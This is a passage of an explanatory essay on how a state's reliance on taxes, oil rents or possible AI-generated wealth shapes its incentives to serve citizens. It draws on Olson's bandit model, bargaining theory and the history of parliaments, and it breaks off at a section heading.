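# Taxes, resource rents and AI wealth: does a government that no longer needs its citizens' money still serve them?

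## What do governments live on, and why might the source matter?

Most governments pay for courts, roads, schools and armies by taxing the people and firms they govern. A smaller number live largely on oil, gas or minerals, which a state can sell abroad while taxing its own people lightly. A long line of work in fiscal sociology, the study of how a state's way of raising money shapes its politics and society, holds that this difference changes how governments behave. A government that needs taxpayers has reason to keep them prosperous and perhaps to give them a say, but has less reason to do either if it has another source of income. Some writers on artificial intelligence have recently borrowed this argument. If machines come to do most of the work, public income could come from automated production instead of wages, and citizens might then be in the same position as those of some oil states,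 whose governments have little need of their taxes.

### Taxes, rents and normal returns

The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), a yearly survey covering the organisation's 38 mostly rich member countries, defines taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments" to government. "Unrequited" means that what people get back is not normally in proportion to what they pay. A household that pays twice as much tax does not get twice as much policing. Unlike a customer who can switch shops, a taxpayer who dislikes the service still owes the tax, so any pressure on the government has to come through elections, protest, evasion or emigration.

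An economic rent is income above what it takes to bring something into production. The normal return is what investors must expect before they will put money into a project at all, and it counts as a cost. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $30 to produce, and that the $30 already includes the return investors insist on. If the barrel sells for $70, the rent is $40. A government can take $31 of that and the company will still drill, because it still earns more than it needed. If the government takes $45, the oil stays in the ground. Rent is therefore unusually attractive to a treasury: in principle the state can take nearly all of it without stopping the activity that produces it. (In practice nobody knows the required return exactly, and companies have every reason to overstate it.)

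Norway's oil tax is an example. All Norwegian companies pay 22 percent tax on their profits. Oil companies pay a further 71.8 percent on what remains, so the two taxes together take 78 kroner of every extra 100 kroner in profit. The official justification for the further tax, given in Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues*, is the "extraordinary returns" from producing oil and gas. The state also owns stakes in the fields and 67 percent of the oil company Equinor. According to Statistics Norway, the state received 664 billion kroner from petroleum in 2025: 374 billion in taxes on extraction, 246 billion from its direct stakes, 35 billion in Equinor dividends and 9 billion in environmental taxes and fees.

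More than half of Norway's oil money arrives as tax. "Tax" describes how the state collects money and "rent" describes the kind of income it collects, so the same money can be both. The literature usually contrasts states that tax with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from rents and little from taxing their own people. This overlap makes that contrast a bit loose. The underlying difference is between a treasury that draws on millions of people's earnings and spending and one that draws on a few very profitable sources.

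### Four budgets compared

Taxes in the average OECD country came to 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024, compared with 45.2 percent in Denmark and 18.3 percent in Mexico. The latest complete breakdown by type of tax is for 2023.

| Share of all tax revenue, 2023 (percent) | OECD average | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' income and capital gains | 23.7 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| Social security contributions | 25.5 | 23.5 | 22.2 |
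| Company profits | 11.9 | 8.6 | 28.8 |
| Property | 5.1 | 11.3 | 2.8 |
| Goods and services, including VAT | 31.3 | 16.6 | 23.0 |
| Other | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

About four fifths of the average country's tax revenue comes from individuals' incomes, social contributions and spending, and an eighth comes from company profits. The United States has no value added tax and relies more on taxing personal income.

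Those American figures cover federal, state and local government together. The federal government alone depends even more on individuals. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a RAND study that forecasts heavy revenue losses if AI displaces workers, puts individual income and payroll taxes at 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024. It describes both as collected from labour income, but this is only partly true of the individual income tax. A surgeon with a $300,000 salary and a $100,000 gain on shares pays individual income tax on both, though only the tax on her salary depends on her going to work. Taxes on labour alone are commonly put at about two thirds of federal revenue. If that is right, about 17 of the 84 percentage points come from taxes on dividends, capital gains, business profits and similar income.

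The distinction matters for AI, because automation that cut the surgeon's salary might well raise the value of her shares. The 84 percent measures how far Washington depends on taxing individuals, and it overstates how far Washington depends on their work. (Adding the first two American entries in the table gives 63.5 percent, which also looks like two thirds, but that sum covers all levels of government and still includes tax on capital gains.)

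Norway's government depends less on oil than its reputation suggests. Its net petroleum income was 702 billion kroner in 2024, roughly 22 percent of the 3,203 billion that Statistics Norway reports as revenue for all levels of government that year. The government deposits this money in an investment fund that the state owns on behalf of its citizens, which was worth $2.2 trillion in May 2026, according to Thorsson's *Norway raises oil, gas revenue forecast to $78 billion for 2026* (2026). It then draws on the fund to cover the gap between spending and non-oil revenue. The Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* puts that gap, adjusted for the business cycle, at 21.5 percent of central government spending in 2024 and a planned 26.8 percent in 2026. For 2027 the government has proposed using 608.4 billion kroner of oil money, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste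 år* (2026) reported in October.

Norwegians still pay a lot of ordinary tax. Taxes other than those on petroleum averaged 44.3 percent of mainland GDP (the economy without offshore oil and gas) in 2000–2009 and 42 percent in the following decade, according to figures in Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus*. Oil money has added to the government's tax revenue but has lowered ordinary taxes only slightly.

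The Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Quarterly Budget Performance Report Q4 of FY 2025* shows that oil brought in 606.5 billion of the government's 1,111.8 billion riyals of revenue in 2025, or 55 percent. The share was down from 60 percent in 2024, mainly because oil revenue fell by 20 percent, while all other revenue rose by only 1 percent. Taxes brought in about 35 percent of revenue, mostly from value added tax, excise duties and a levy on foreign workers. *مستويات قياسية للإيرادات غير النفطية تعيد هيكلة دخل السعودية* (2026), a report on record non-oil revenue in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, puts the non-oil share at 7 percent in 2011, 27 percent in 2015 and 45 percent in 2026. Saudi Arabia still counts as a rentier state, but it now taxes its residents' spending much more heavily than it did fifteen years ago.

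Governments also borrow. Saudi Arabia covered its entire 2025 deficit of 276.6 billion riyals with debt. But lenders expect to be repaid from future taxes or rents, so borrowing only delays a state's need for that income.

The two kinds of income also rise and fall for different reasons. Norway's petroleum income was 1,285 billion kroner in 2022 and little more than half that in 2024. The estimate for 2026 was first 521 billion, but by May the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) had raised it to 686 billion, after war in Iran pushed up energy prices. These swings had nothing to do with the schooling, health or effort of ordinary Norwegians. Income tax receipts, by contrast, grow when people earn more, so a government that relies on them has a financial reason to educate its population.

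### Goldscheid, Schumpeter and the tax state

Fiscal sociology got its name and its first major dispute in Vienna during the First World War. Rudolf Goldscheid, a social scientist, published a book on state finance, *Staatssozialismus oder Staatskapitalismus* ("State Socialism or State Capitalism"), that sold out at once. *Eccentric Circles* (Wasserman 2023) recounts that by April 1919 people regarded him as the world's leading authority on the new subject. His fame did not last, and readers often misunderstood him even at its height.

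*Perpetual Crisis in the Tax State* (Wagner, 2011) describes how Goldscheid and Joseph Schumpeter disagreed over Austria's enormous war debt. Goldscheid thought the debt marked a crisis for any state that lives on taxation, and that the way out was for the state to work with its own capital. Schumpeter, an economist who soon afterwards became Austria's finance minister, argued that a single levy on private wealth could bring the debt down, and that the state could then go back to living on taxes.

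Schumpeter (1918) made this case in *The Crisis of the Tax State (excerpt)*, an essay that went well beyond the debt. He held that the war had exposed, not caused, a deeper crisis in modern societies. He also traced the modern state to fiscal need. Rulers faced shared emergencies that called for public money, and the machinery for raising it grew into the state. He thought tax and state were so closely bound together that the term "tax state" was almost redundant.

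Goldscheid and Schumpeter were both too gloomy about taxation. Musgrave (1992), in *Schumpeter's Crisis of the Tax State*, concluded that they had underestimated the tax state's resilience and its capacity to support growing budgets. Later figures support this conclusion, with the average OECD tax take rising from 24.9 percent of GDP in 1965 to 34.1 percent in 2024. But all this growth happened while most people had wages to tax, and Goldscheid's proposal would seem less dated if that changed. A government that held large shareholdings in AI companies, or ran automated production itself, would be quite close to the capital-owning state he had in mind. Neither man's remedy for the debt settles whether a state that can support itself goes on treating its people well.

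### The three claims

The worry about AI and public money rests on three claims:

1. Governments serve people better when they need those people's taxes.
2. Rents weaken that need, so governments that live on rents serve their people less well or answer to them less.
3. Public income from AI would act on governments as rents do.

The Intelligence Curse, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, connects taxes, resource rents and AI wealth. The title refers to the loss of incentive to invest in people once AI produces the wealth. Drago and Laine argue that states build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because these raise what citizens produce, and so what the state can collect. Oil states can do without that revenue, and states that live on AI could too.

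Each claim needs its own evidence. The first contains two mechanisms that are easy to confuse. One is investment, in which a ruler educates people because educated people yield more tax. The other is bargaining, in which taxpayers can resist, so the ruler offers them services or a share of power in return for their consent. A dictator might invest heavily without bargaining at all. Proving the second claim would not establish the first, because oil could keep autocrats in office by paying for a large police force rather than by removing the need for taxes. The third claim is an analogy, and it could fail even if the other two held, because income from AI may differ from income from oil in ways that matter.

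Norway gets well under half of its earnings from oil, so it is a poor example of a state that lives mainly on resources. Drago and Laine include it among such states, while giving its oil share as about 30 percent and Saudi Arabia's as 75 percent. The recent official accounts give lower figures for both.

### Money, work, soldiers and votes

Governments need people for more than money. They need workers to run hospitals, ministries and power stations, and soldiers and police who will follow orders. Where elections matter, they also need votes. Citizens can also threaten to revolt, and how seriously a ruler takes that threat depends a good deal on whether soldiers would fire on them.

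Oil mostly removes a government's need for its citizens' money, but the government still needs other things from them. In Saudi Arabia, for example, oil supplied over half of government revenue in 2025, while pay for government employees, at 574.5 billion riyals, took 41 percent of all spending. Some of that pay may be a way of sharing out the oil money, but the state still could not function without its nurses, clerks and soldiers. Oil states are therefore evidence about what happens when a government needs less of its people's money but still needs their labour and obedience.

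Drago and Laine expect AI to go further than oil wealth has in any state, with machines replacing people across the economy, the army and the bureaucracy. A citizen with no job and no taxable income would still have a vote, because its force comes from law and does not depend on what the voter can produce. But a government can ignore an election it has lost, and the prospect of strikes or of soldiers refusing orders has often stopped governments from doing so. If machines did the work and the policing, citizens would have much less power to enforce the result.

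### Two meanings of "replacing taxation"

Talk of AI wealth replacing taxation can mean that a government would stop taxing wages and household spending and tax AI companies heavily instead. This is still taxation, so the government would have to write a tax code, audit accounts and deal with taxpayers who can lobby, threaten to leave or hide their profits. Drago and Laine describe this version, in which taxes survive but only corporations pay them. It would be a big change, since company taxes now bring in about 12 percent of the average OECD country's tax revenue.

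A government might instead replace taxes altogether and live on dividends from shares it owns, or on the earnings of automated systems it runs itself. It would then have no taxpayers to bargain with, and whoever managed the shares or controlled the systems would have power over public money. Norway both taxes its oil companies and owns part of the fields, while still collecting ordinary taxes from nearly everyone. If a state gave up those ordinary taxes and relied on taxing companies, a handful of large firms could withhold its income, whereas under full state ownership perhaps nobody outside the government could.

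## Why would a ruler who needs taxes provide public goods?

Oil affects a ruler's motive to invest in his taxpayers quite differently from his motive to bargain with them. The investment motive is simpler, because it applies even to a ruler who answers to nobody and cares only about his own income.

### The bandit who settles down

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) opens with a villager in southern Italy who defended monarchy by saying that the king owns the country and so repairs it, as a landlord repairs bad wiring. Mancur Olson, an American economist, thought this was half right. He gave the example of Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China who taxed people heavily but used his army to drive off bandits. Most of Feng's subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits.

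A roving bandit takes whatever he can find, and people who expect him produce little. A "stationary bandit", who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, gains more by taking a regular share of what people produce. They keep the rest, so they have a reason to plant and save, and he can collect again next year. He will also pay for courts, roads or anything else that raises taxable output, if the extra revenue exceeds the cost.

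Olson called this stake in a country's output an "encompassing interest". A ruler who collects a third of all income also collects a third of whatever a new road adds. He keeps spending on public goods until the last dollar adds only three dollars to national income, since his share of three dollars is one. He does not build a road that would add two dollars for each dollar spent, though the country would gain from it. His subjects may still be far better off than under roving bandits, because the first steps from disorder to order bring such large gains.

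McGuire and Olson (1996) turned this argument into a formal model in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, and Azfar and McGuire (2001) restate it compactly in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*. Output, Y, rises with spending on public goods, G, and falls as the tax rate, T, rises, because taxes discourage work and investment. The autocrat chooses G and T to maximise TY − G, his tax receipts minus what he spends on public goods. He raises the tax rate until a further rise would shrink output too much to increase his receipts. He spends on public goods until the last dollar spent adds 1/T dollars to output, which is Olson's three dollars when T is one third. A government that did not seek to enrich itself would collect only what it spent on public goods, so TY = G.

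### A worked example with oil

Suppose that citizens produce 20√G when the ruler spends G on public goods. The square root means that each further unit adds less than the one before: the first 9 units bring output to 60, and the next 7 add only 20. Suppose also that a tax of 30 percent brings in the most revenue. (Olson argued that the revenue-maximising rate should not depend on how much the ruler spends on public goods, so it is reasonable to hold the rate fixed.)

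Suppose a ruler spends G on public goods, output is 20√G, and he collects 30 percent of output in tax. After paying for the public goods, he keeps 6√G − G. An extra unit of spending raises his tax revenue by 3/√G, so he increases spending until that gain falls to 1, which happens when G is 9. Output is then 60, and he collects 18 and keeps 9. If he put all his tax revenue into public goods, he could spend 36, and output would be 120.

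If the ruler also receives 100 a year from oil, he keeps 100 + 6√G − G, and his best choice of G is still 9. The oil makes him much richer, but it doesn't change what another unit of public goods costs him or how much revenue it brings in. The last four columns of the table show what he keeps in each case.

| Spent on public goods | Citizens' output | Tax at 30% | Keeps: no rent | Keeps: rent of 100 | Keeps: rent of 100, no tax | Keeps: no rent, output a sixth as high |
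|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 3 | 2.75 | 102.75 | 99.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 12 | 8 | 108 | 96 | −2 |
| 9 | 60 | 18 | 9 | 109 | 91 | −6 |
| 16 | 80 | 24 | 8 | 108 | 84 | −12 |

If the oil leads him to stop taxing, he keeps 100 − G. Every unit of public goods is then a pure loss to him, so he spends nothing. (Output also falls to zero, which is an oddity of the formula. In reality people can feed themselves without a state, though usually not well.)

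A ruler who cares only about money would keep taxing even with oil income, because he prefers 109 to 100. Even if the tax office cost 5 a year to run, it would be worth having with or without oil. He would give up taxes only if collecting them had a drawback other than expense, such as unrest, that he would tolerate when poor but not when rich. The investment model therefore does not explain why a government with oil would stop taxing.

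In the last column, people's output falls to a sixth at every level of G. The ruler now collects √G instead of 6√G, and he spends 0.25 instead of 9. A rent of 100 would again make no difference to his spending. Cutting the tax rate from 30 to 5 percent while output stayed high would have the same effect as the fall in output, because his spending depends on how much extra tax he gets from another unit of it. The size of the drop depends on the square root. With a fourth root, the same loss of output would cut his spending by a factor of about 11 instead of 36.

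In this model, a windfall alone does no harm. Public goods disappear if the ruler stops taxing people, and they nearly disappear if people produce too little to be worth investing in. Writers on oil have mostly worried about governments that stop taxing, while Drago and Laine's argument about AI mainly concerns people who produce little.

A ruler who might lose power spends less on public goods, because schools and roads pay off slowly and he collects the extra tax only if he is still in office. With an even chance of lasting that long, he maximises 3√G − G and spends 2.25 instead of 9. Olson thought that this was the main weakness of autocracy, and that a ruler who expected to be gone next year would seize property like a roving bandit. Oil could lengthen a ruler's time in office by paying for guards, or shorten it by attracting rivals who want the oil. *Proprietary Public Finance*, a study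 of states that a ruler in effect owns, concludes that where several such rulers compete, their contests for power use up all the savings that public security brings.

### Taxpayers who can leave or hide

Olson's ruler provides roads but gives his subjects no say in how he governs. To gain a say, taxpayers need some way to withhold their money. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that a government seeking revenue may gain by bargaining with the people whose assets it wants to tax. The government defers to their wishes on policy, and they pay more willingly. Taxpayers can get better terms as their assets become more mobile. A merchant can ship her stock elsewhere or hide it, but a landowner cannot take his fields abroad, and a royal official can easily count them. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, likewise linked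 the spread of movable property in the eighteenth century to wealthy people's new ability to leave.

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) shows when such a threat succeeds. In its game, the government takes something from a citizen, who can accept the loss, leave or protest. If she protests, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her, and she then decides whether to stay. If she has nowhere better to go, she will stay whatever happens, so the government ignores her. If she would leave, the government gives back what it took only if her support is worth more. Her protest therefore works only if she has a credible way out and the government needs her support. "Leaving" here includes working less, moving savings and voting for somebody else.

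Suppose an investor earns 100 a year and has always paid 20 percent in tax. The government raises her rate to 30 percent, and she threatens to withdraw her money after this year. The government can keep the higher rate and collect 30 once, or restore the old rate and collect 20 every year. It does better to restore the old rate if it values each year's revenue more than a third as much as the previous year's, which any government that expects to survive will do. If she can't withdraw her money because it is invested in a mine or a field, the government can keep the higher rate and collect 30 every year.

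A government can promise investors low taxes and break the promise once it needs their money less. Clark and colleagues suggest that this is why some rulers accepted parliaments in addition to adopting good policies. Investors who doubt a ruler's word may trust an institution that can stop him from breaking it.

This mechanism gives power to people who can withdraw something valuable, and there may be few of them. Bates and Lien describe particular sections of the private sector gaining control over policy. These people might ask for courts and ports that everyone can use, or just as easily for a tax exemption for themselves. Clark and colleagues cite Mexico between 1876 and 1929, where governments looked after technically advanced industries and preyed on most of the population.

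People who cannot move abroad can still evade taxes. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi studied how rulers deal with this. She calls the solution "quasi-voluntary compliance", which her *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (2019) describes as obeying a legal demand out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. People are more likely to pay in this way if the government keeps its promises, treats them fairly and punishes those who do not pay.

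Punishing tax cheats matters even to honest taxpayers, because nobody likes to pay for a neighbour who cheats. A tax office might, for example, be able to inspect 50 of a town's 1,000 households. If 950 pay willingly, the office can inspect every household that doesn't. If 500 refuse, it can inspect only one in ten of them, and the households that paid start to feel foolish. Willing payment makes taxes cheap to collect, and a ruler can protect it by giving people something for their money. Levi describes a "virtuous circle" in which good government brings compliance, and the revenue then pays for better services.

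Levi's evidence for this circle is suggestive but not strong. She and two colleagues used African survey data that recorded people's stated willingness to pay tax, not whether they paid. She also reports later research in which people's trust depended more on what they expected from government than on the services they got. Badly served rural people often trusted their government more than people with fairly decent services did. If that is common, a ruler may be able to keep taxpayers willing to pay without serving them especially well.

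Still, Levi's argument covers many more people than Bates and Lien's, since even a peasant can hide part of a harvest. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* applies a similar theory to early states, and counts labour among the revenues that rulers had to bargain for. It predicts that rulers who depend heavily on taxpayers will provide more public goods and be more accountable, and that rulers will use more coercion where taxpayers have little to bargain with.

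### What oil does to a bargain

Clark and colleagues say that resource money makes a government "autonomous", meaning that it no longer has to make concessions to get revenue. This does not follow from the tax example. With a rent of 100 a year, a government that refuses concessions gets 130 this year and 100 in later years, while one that makes them gets 120 every year. The rent adds the same amount to both incomes, so it doesn't affect the comparison, just as it didn't for Olson's ruler.

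Oil weakens the bargain only if the ruler is giving up something other than money, as he usually is. A king who lets a parliament decide on wars, for example, gives up power because he badly needs the revenue. Suppose he values income at its square root, so that extra money matters less the richer he is, and taxpayers offer him 7 for control over foreign policy. The offer raises the value of his income from 3 to 4 if he already has 9, but only from about 10.4 to 10.8 if he has 109. If he values the control he would lose at 0.5 on the same scale, he would accept the offer when poor and refuse it when rich.

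In the earlier example, the king would spend 9 on public goods whether or not he had oil. Spending 9 now leaves him with the most money later, and he still prefers more money to less, however little he values the extra. But a windfall makes him less willing to bargain, because bargaining often means giving up power for money. A ruler with oil could therefore still build good roads while governing without a parliament.

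### Rulers who need votes or fear revolt

Olson's autocrat profits from the economy only through taxes. A ruling majority also earns wages and profits, so it has a larger stake in output even if its motives are no better. If the majority earns 60 percent of all income and the tax rate stays at 30 percent, its after-tax income is 42 percent of output. It also controls the 30 percent collected in taxes, which brings its stake to 72 percent. It would like to spend about 52 on public goods, which maximizes its share of output minus the cost of those goods, 14.4√G − G. Taxes can pay for only 36, so without oil the majority spends all the revenue on public goods. With an oil rent of 100, it can spend the full 52 and have about 91 left to share out.

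They might prefer to use the oil money to abolish the tax. They would then still spend 36 on public goods, because public goods would still raise their own earnings. The autocrat in the same position spends nothing. The people who control the money here also earn a living in the economy, so they have a reason to fund public goods even without a tax.

McGuire and Olson proved that a majority with a large enough share of market income takes nothing from the minority and provides the ideal amount of public goods. Real majorities may well behave worse. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay on classical Athens, argues that bargaining between politicians and the poor majority led the state to extract as much revenue as it could. Organised minorities can do more damage. Olson reckoned that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity, so it has reason to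 keep seeking favours until they cost society a hundred times what it gains.

The threat of removal can also work without any such calculation by the government. The economist Daron Acemoglu describes a state that is politically weak, meaning that society can control it, but whose citizens let it tax heavily as long as enough of the money goes into public goods. He suggests this may fit the rich OECD countries. Oil would not obviously upset such an arrangement, because voters could dismiss a government for wasting oil money just as they could for wasting taxes.

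An autocrat who fears revolt may also spend more when he has oil, since he has more to lose. Suppose the ruler who spends 9 faces a 10 percent chance of a revolt in which he loses everything, and spending 16 would remove that risk. Without oil, spending 9 leaves him 8.1 on average (a 90 percent chance of keeping 9), while spending 16 leaves him a certain 8, so he spends 9. With an oil income of 100, spending 9 leaves him 98.1 on average and spending 16 leaves him 108, so he spends 16.

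The ruler could instead hire more police. But the extra 7 of public goods brings in 6 more in tax, so it costs him only 1, and police would have to be very cheap to be the better choice. If he collected no taxes, the extra public goods would cost him the full 7, and repression would be much more attractive. Taxing people therefore makes it cheaper to keep them content. Olson doubted that revolt was much of a threat in the first place, because each rebel risks his own life for a benefit that everybody shares, and determined autocrats have survived while inflicting terrible suffering.

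### What the model leaves out

McGuire and Olson treat public goods only as a means of raising output. *Public production goods and excess tax burden*, a lecture chapter that extends their model, adds that people also value many public goods for their own sake. A hospital that treats the retired may do nothing for output, in which case Olson's autocrat would never build it, though voters might insist on it. This difference matters most when people produce little. If output fell to a sixth of its level, the majority in the example would want to spend only 1.44 on public goods as an investment, even with a rent of 100, but there is no reason to think they would want less health care.

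The autocrat may also choose public goods that help him and harm his subjects. A road, for example, can give tax collectors as well as traders access to a village. In *A Model of a Predatory State*, Polak and Moselle (2005) found that a predatory state's ability to provide public goods can leave people worse off once taxes adjust, because the state provides the kinds that raise revenue.

Schools are a harder case, because educated people may be both more productive and better at organising against a ruler. Suppose that raising public spending from 4 to 9 increases the tax take as before, so the ruler keeps 9 after spending instead of 8, but also creates a 10 percent chance that he loses everything. Without oil he builds the schools, because a 90 percent chance of keeping 9 is worth 8.1 on average, slightly more than 8. With an oil rent of 100, he would be risking 109 to gain 1, so he doesn't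 build them.

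## Did the need for taxes bring about representative government?

A medieval king normally paid for his household and courts out of his own lands, court fines and customary dues. War cost far more than these brought in, so he had to raise money elsewhere. From the late twelfth century, kings in Spain, England, France and elsewhere called assemblies of nobles, clergy and townsmen, often to ask for war taxes. The usual reading is that kings gave up some control over policy because they needed the money. Historians and political scientists disagree about how much of this is right.

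### War and the power to refuse

Charles Tilly, an American sociologist, gave the best-known account in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Rulers who wanted to survive had to raise armies, and they built treasuries and tax offices to pay for them. Their subjects resisted, so rulers granted legal rights, courts and assemblies in return for cooperation. How much they conceded depended on what they could take from their subjects. In Venice and the Dutch Republic, merchants held the money and could lend or withhold it, and they largely ran the government. Russia had little commerce to tax, so the tsars gave landlords power over the peasants and took soldiers and service in return.

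Taxpayers also needed a way to act together. Rulers across Europe and Asia held councils of nobles, but Cox, Dincecco and Onorato find that rulers called in representatives of towns only after self-governing cities had formed, which happened in Europe and not elsewhere.

The best evidence that war led to representation comes from German towns. Dortmund came out of a twenty-month siege in 1389 with heavy debts and levied special wealth taxes in 1393, 1395 and 1396. Its citizens revolted, and in 1400 the city gave them six seats on its council. The city then kept taxes high and spent more on public building. *Wars, Taxation, and Representation* (Becker, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same pattern in 2,340 towns between 1290 and 1710.

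Becker and colleagues used the sex of the leading local noble's firstborn child to isolate the effect of war on town councils, because a rich town might both attract attackers and have a strong council. A firstborn daughter made a war over the succession more likely, and probably didn't affect the council in any other way. Each extra war raised the chance that citizens elected their council by 2 to 3 percentage points, added about two members to the council, and raised the chance that craft or merchant guilds had a permanent seat by 13 points. Wars also led towns to adopt lasting taxes on income, wealth and inheritances.

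Bosshart and Weigand (2025) found nearly the opposite for the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48. They used planned troop movements, taken from secret military communications, to estimate the war's effect on each town. Rulers gained power during the war because somebody had to prevent plunder and organise supplies. Afterwards they used that power for propaganda and repression, and parliaments disappeared. The resulting regimes lasted for centuries and provided fewer public goods.

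Both findings could be true, since a town might gain an elected council while its prince got rid of the assembly for the whole territory. War gave taxpayers power only while the ruler needed their cooperation to collect taxes, and an army could end that need. In 1653 the Elector of Brandenburg got money for a standing army from his assembly, partly by confirming the landowners' power over their peasants. He later used soldiers to help collect taxes that the assembly had not approved.

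### England's Parliament

Accounts of how taxation led to representation in England usually begin with Magna Carta, the charter that rebel barons forced on King John in 1215 after he had lost a war in France and run short of money. *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (Boucoyannis, 2015) reverses the order, arguing that the barons rebelled because John had already been so good at extracting money. Adjusted for inflation, he had raised more than six times as much in seventeen years as his predecessor had in thirty. Only two of the charter's 63 articles concerned taxation, and later versions left both out.

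Boucoyannis argues that representation began as a duty. The king ordered counties and towns to send representatives with full legal power to bind them, so that nobody at home could reject a tax afterwards. The communities paid for this, and a knight's attendance could cost double his daily wage for military service. For a long time these representatives only approved what the king and the nobles had agreed. By 1400 Parliament had asked kings forty times to reconfirm Magna Carta in return for taxes, which suggests that it mostly got promises they did not keep.

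On this account, Parliament lasted because the king could tax his nobles as well as his towns, which gave the nobles a reason to keep attending and to try to limit what he took. Many continental kings were too weak to tax their nobles and negotiated only with towns, which could not defend an assembly by themselves. Taxation still matters here, but as a burden that led powerful people to organise rather than as part of a fair exchange. A ruler who lived on rents would give them less reason to organise.

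The other famous English episode is the revolution of 1688, after which the Crown could no longer tax without Parliament's consent. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that this limit made the government richer. Earlier Stuart kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend and had sometimes failed to repay them, so lenders were wary. A king who needed Parliament for his next tax could not easily cheat lenders from the class that sat in it. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to about 3 percent in the 1730s. At the lower rate, the same tax revenue could cover the interest on nearly five times as much debt.

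In North and Weingast's account, representation comes first and the extra revenue follows. Boucoyannis cites research on eleven countries between 1660 and 1914 which found that governments limited by parliaments raised more revenue than others. The same pattern could appear whether high taxes had produced the parliaments or the parliaments had made high taxes possible, so it is hard to learn from it which came first.

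The two directions are not entirely separate, though, because a king who expects a parliament to double his revenue has a fiscal reason to call one. The figures would be more misleading if parliaments had arisen for reasons unrelated to money. *The Ecclesiastical Roots of Representation and Consent* (2018) describes one such origin, in which the Church first adopted representation and consent for its own assemblies and lay rulers then copied the practice.

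### Emperors who taxed without asking

Imperial China is a harder case for the fiscal argument, because its emperors depended on taxing their own population but had no parliament. Stasavage (2020), in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, estimates that China in 1086 and the Abbasid caliphate, based in Iraq, in 850 took more than ten times as large a share of output as the kings of England and France did around 1300. The emperors had officials who could survey the soil, estimate what each field should yield and tax it accordingly. Philip the Fair, king of France from 1285 to 1314, had a reputation as a great centraliser, but his permanent central staff numbered only a few dozen, so he had to negotiate with one local group after another.

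Stasavage concludes that early representation was often found in weak states. Rulers all needed revenue, and they shared power where they could not raise it on their own. *Origins of Early Democracy* (Ahmed and Stasavage, 2020) argues that ruling councils were more likely where rulers could not easily tell what people produced, because council members could tell them. Distance made assemblies harder to hold, and Stasavage has suggested that the difficulty of communication helps explain why they did not spread across all of Europe.

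The order of events also mattered. In Europe, assemblies were well established before rulers built large bureaucracies, so the two developed together. The Arab conquerors of Iraq had governed by consultation at home, but they took over a working tax bureaucracy from the Sasanian empire and soon had little need to consult anyone.

Stasavage's view that English kings were weak and Boucoyannis's view that they were strong can both be right, because Stasavage compares them with China's rulers and Boucoyannis with France's. In the 1290s England could match France's revenue "pound for pound" with less than a fifth of the population, so it raised more than five times as much per head. It could still have been far weaker than China.

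By the late eighteenth century the ranking had changed. Estimates quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Was there ever a Chinese tea party?* (2011) put imperial taxes at 5 percent of national product in China and 12 to 15 percent in Russia. Taxes took 9 to 13 percent of commodity production in France and 16 to 24 percent in Britain. (The French and British figures would be lower as shares of national product, because commodity production leaves out services.) Russia took a larger share than France and also demanded heavy labour and military service, yet it had no national parliament. China's share had fallen from about 13 percent in 1080, and its people had gained no parliament either. Unlimited power did not guarantee a large income. Ma and Rubin point out that the rulers of Spain and the Ottoman Empire had trouble collecting taxes.

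### Who got a say

American colonists were electing assemblies long before they revolted under the slogan "no taxation without representation". Virginia's first assembly met in 1619. Stasavage explains these assemblies by a shortage of labour. Land was plentiful, and British settlers could refuse to come or could move elsewhere, so the companies that ran the colonies had to offer them political rights. The same shortage encouraged slavery. Enslaved Africans were brought by force, and those who escaped could hardly blend into the free population. Their work was very valuable to their rulers but brought them no rights. To gain rights, people had to be able to withhold what their rulers needed, much as Bates and Lien argue about mobile assets.

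When Parliament in London taxed the colonists directly in 1765, it threatened a right they already had. The colonists paid much less tax than people in Britain, so heavy taxes can't explain the revolt. Boucoyannis also points out that Britain's demand for taxes and the colonists' demand for representation led to war rather than a bargain.

Duties on beer, salt, soap and other ordinary goods raised much of the money for Britain's eighteenth-century wars, and most of the people in Britain who paid them had no vote. Even after the reform of 1832, only a small fraction of the population could vote. Prussia openly tied votes to taxes from 1849. It divided voters into three classes that each paid a third of the taxes, and gave each class the same number of electors, so a few rich men could choose as many electors as thousands of labourers. A government that depends on taxes may listen mainly to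 the people who pay the most.

Mass armies are a better explanation of how poorer men got the vote. Stasavage argues that rulers who could not force people to fight offered them political rights instead. Swedish reformers campaigned around 1900 for "one man, one gun, one vote", and Sweden brought in general conscription shortly before it gave most men the vote. Britain's 1918 reform gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men of 19 who had served in the war.

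But Stasavage notes that a state with a capable bureaucracy can conscript people without giving them rights. Prussia made military service compulsory in 1814, more than thirty years before it had an elected parliament, and it kept its three-class voting system until 1918. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without asking them to fight. Still, a government that needs millions of willing soldiers has a reason to please people who own nothing it can tax, and it would lose that reason if machines did the fighting.

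### Mines, estates and slaves

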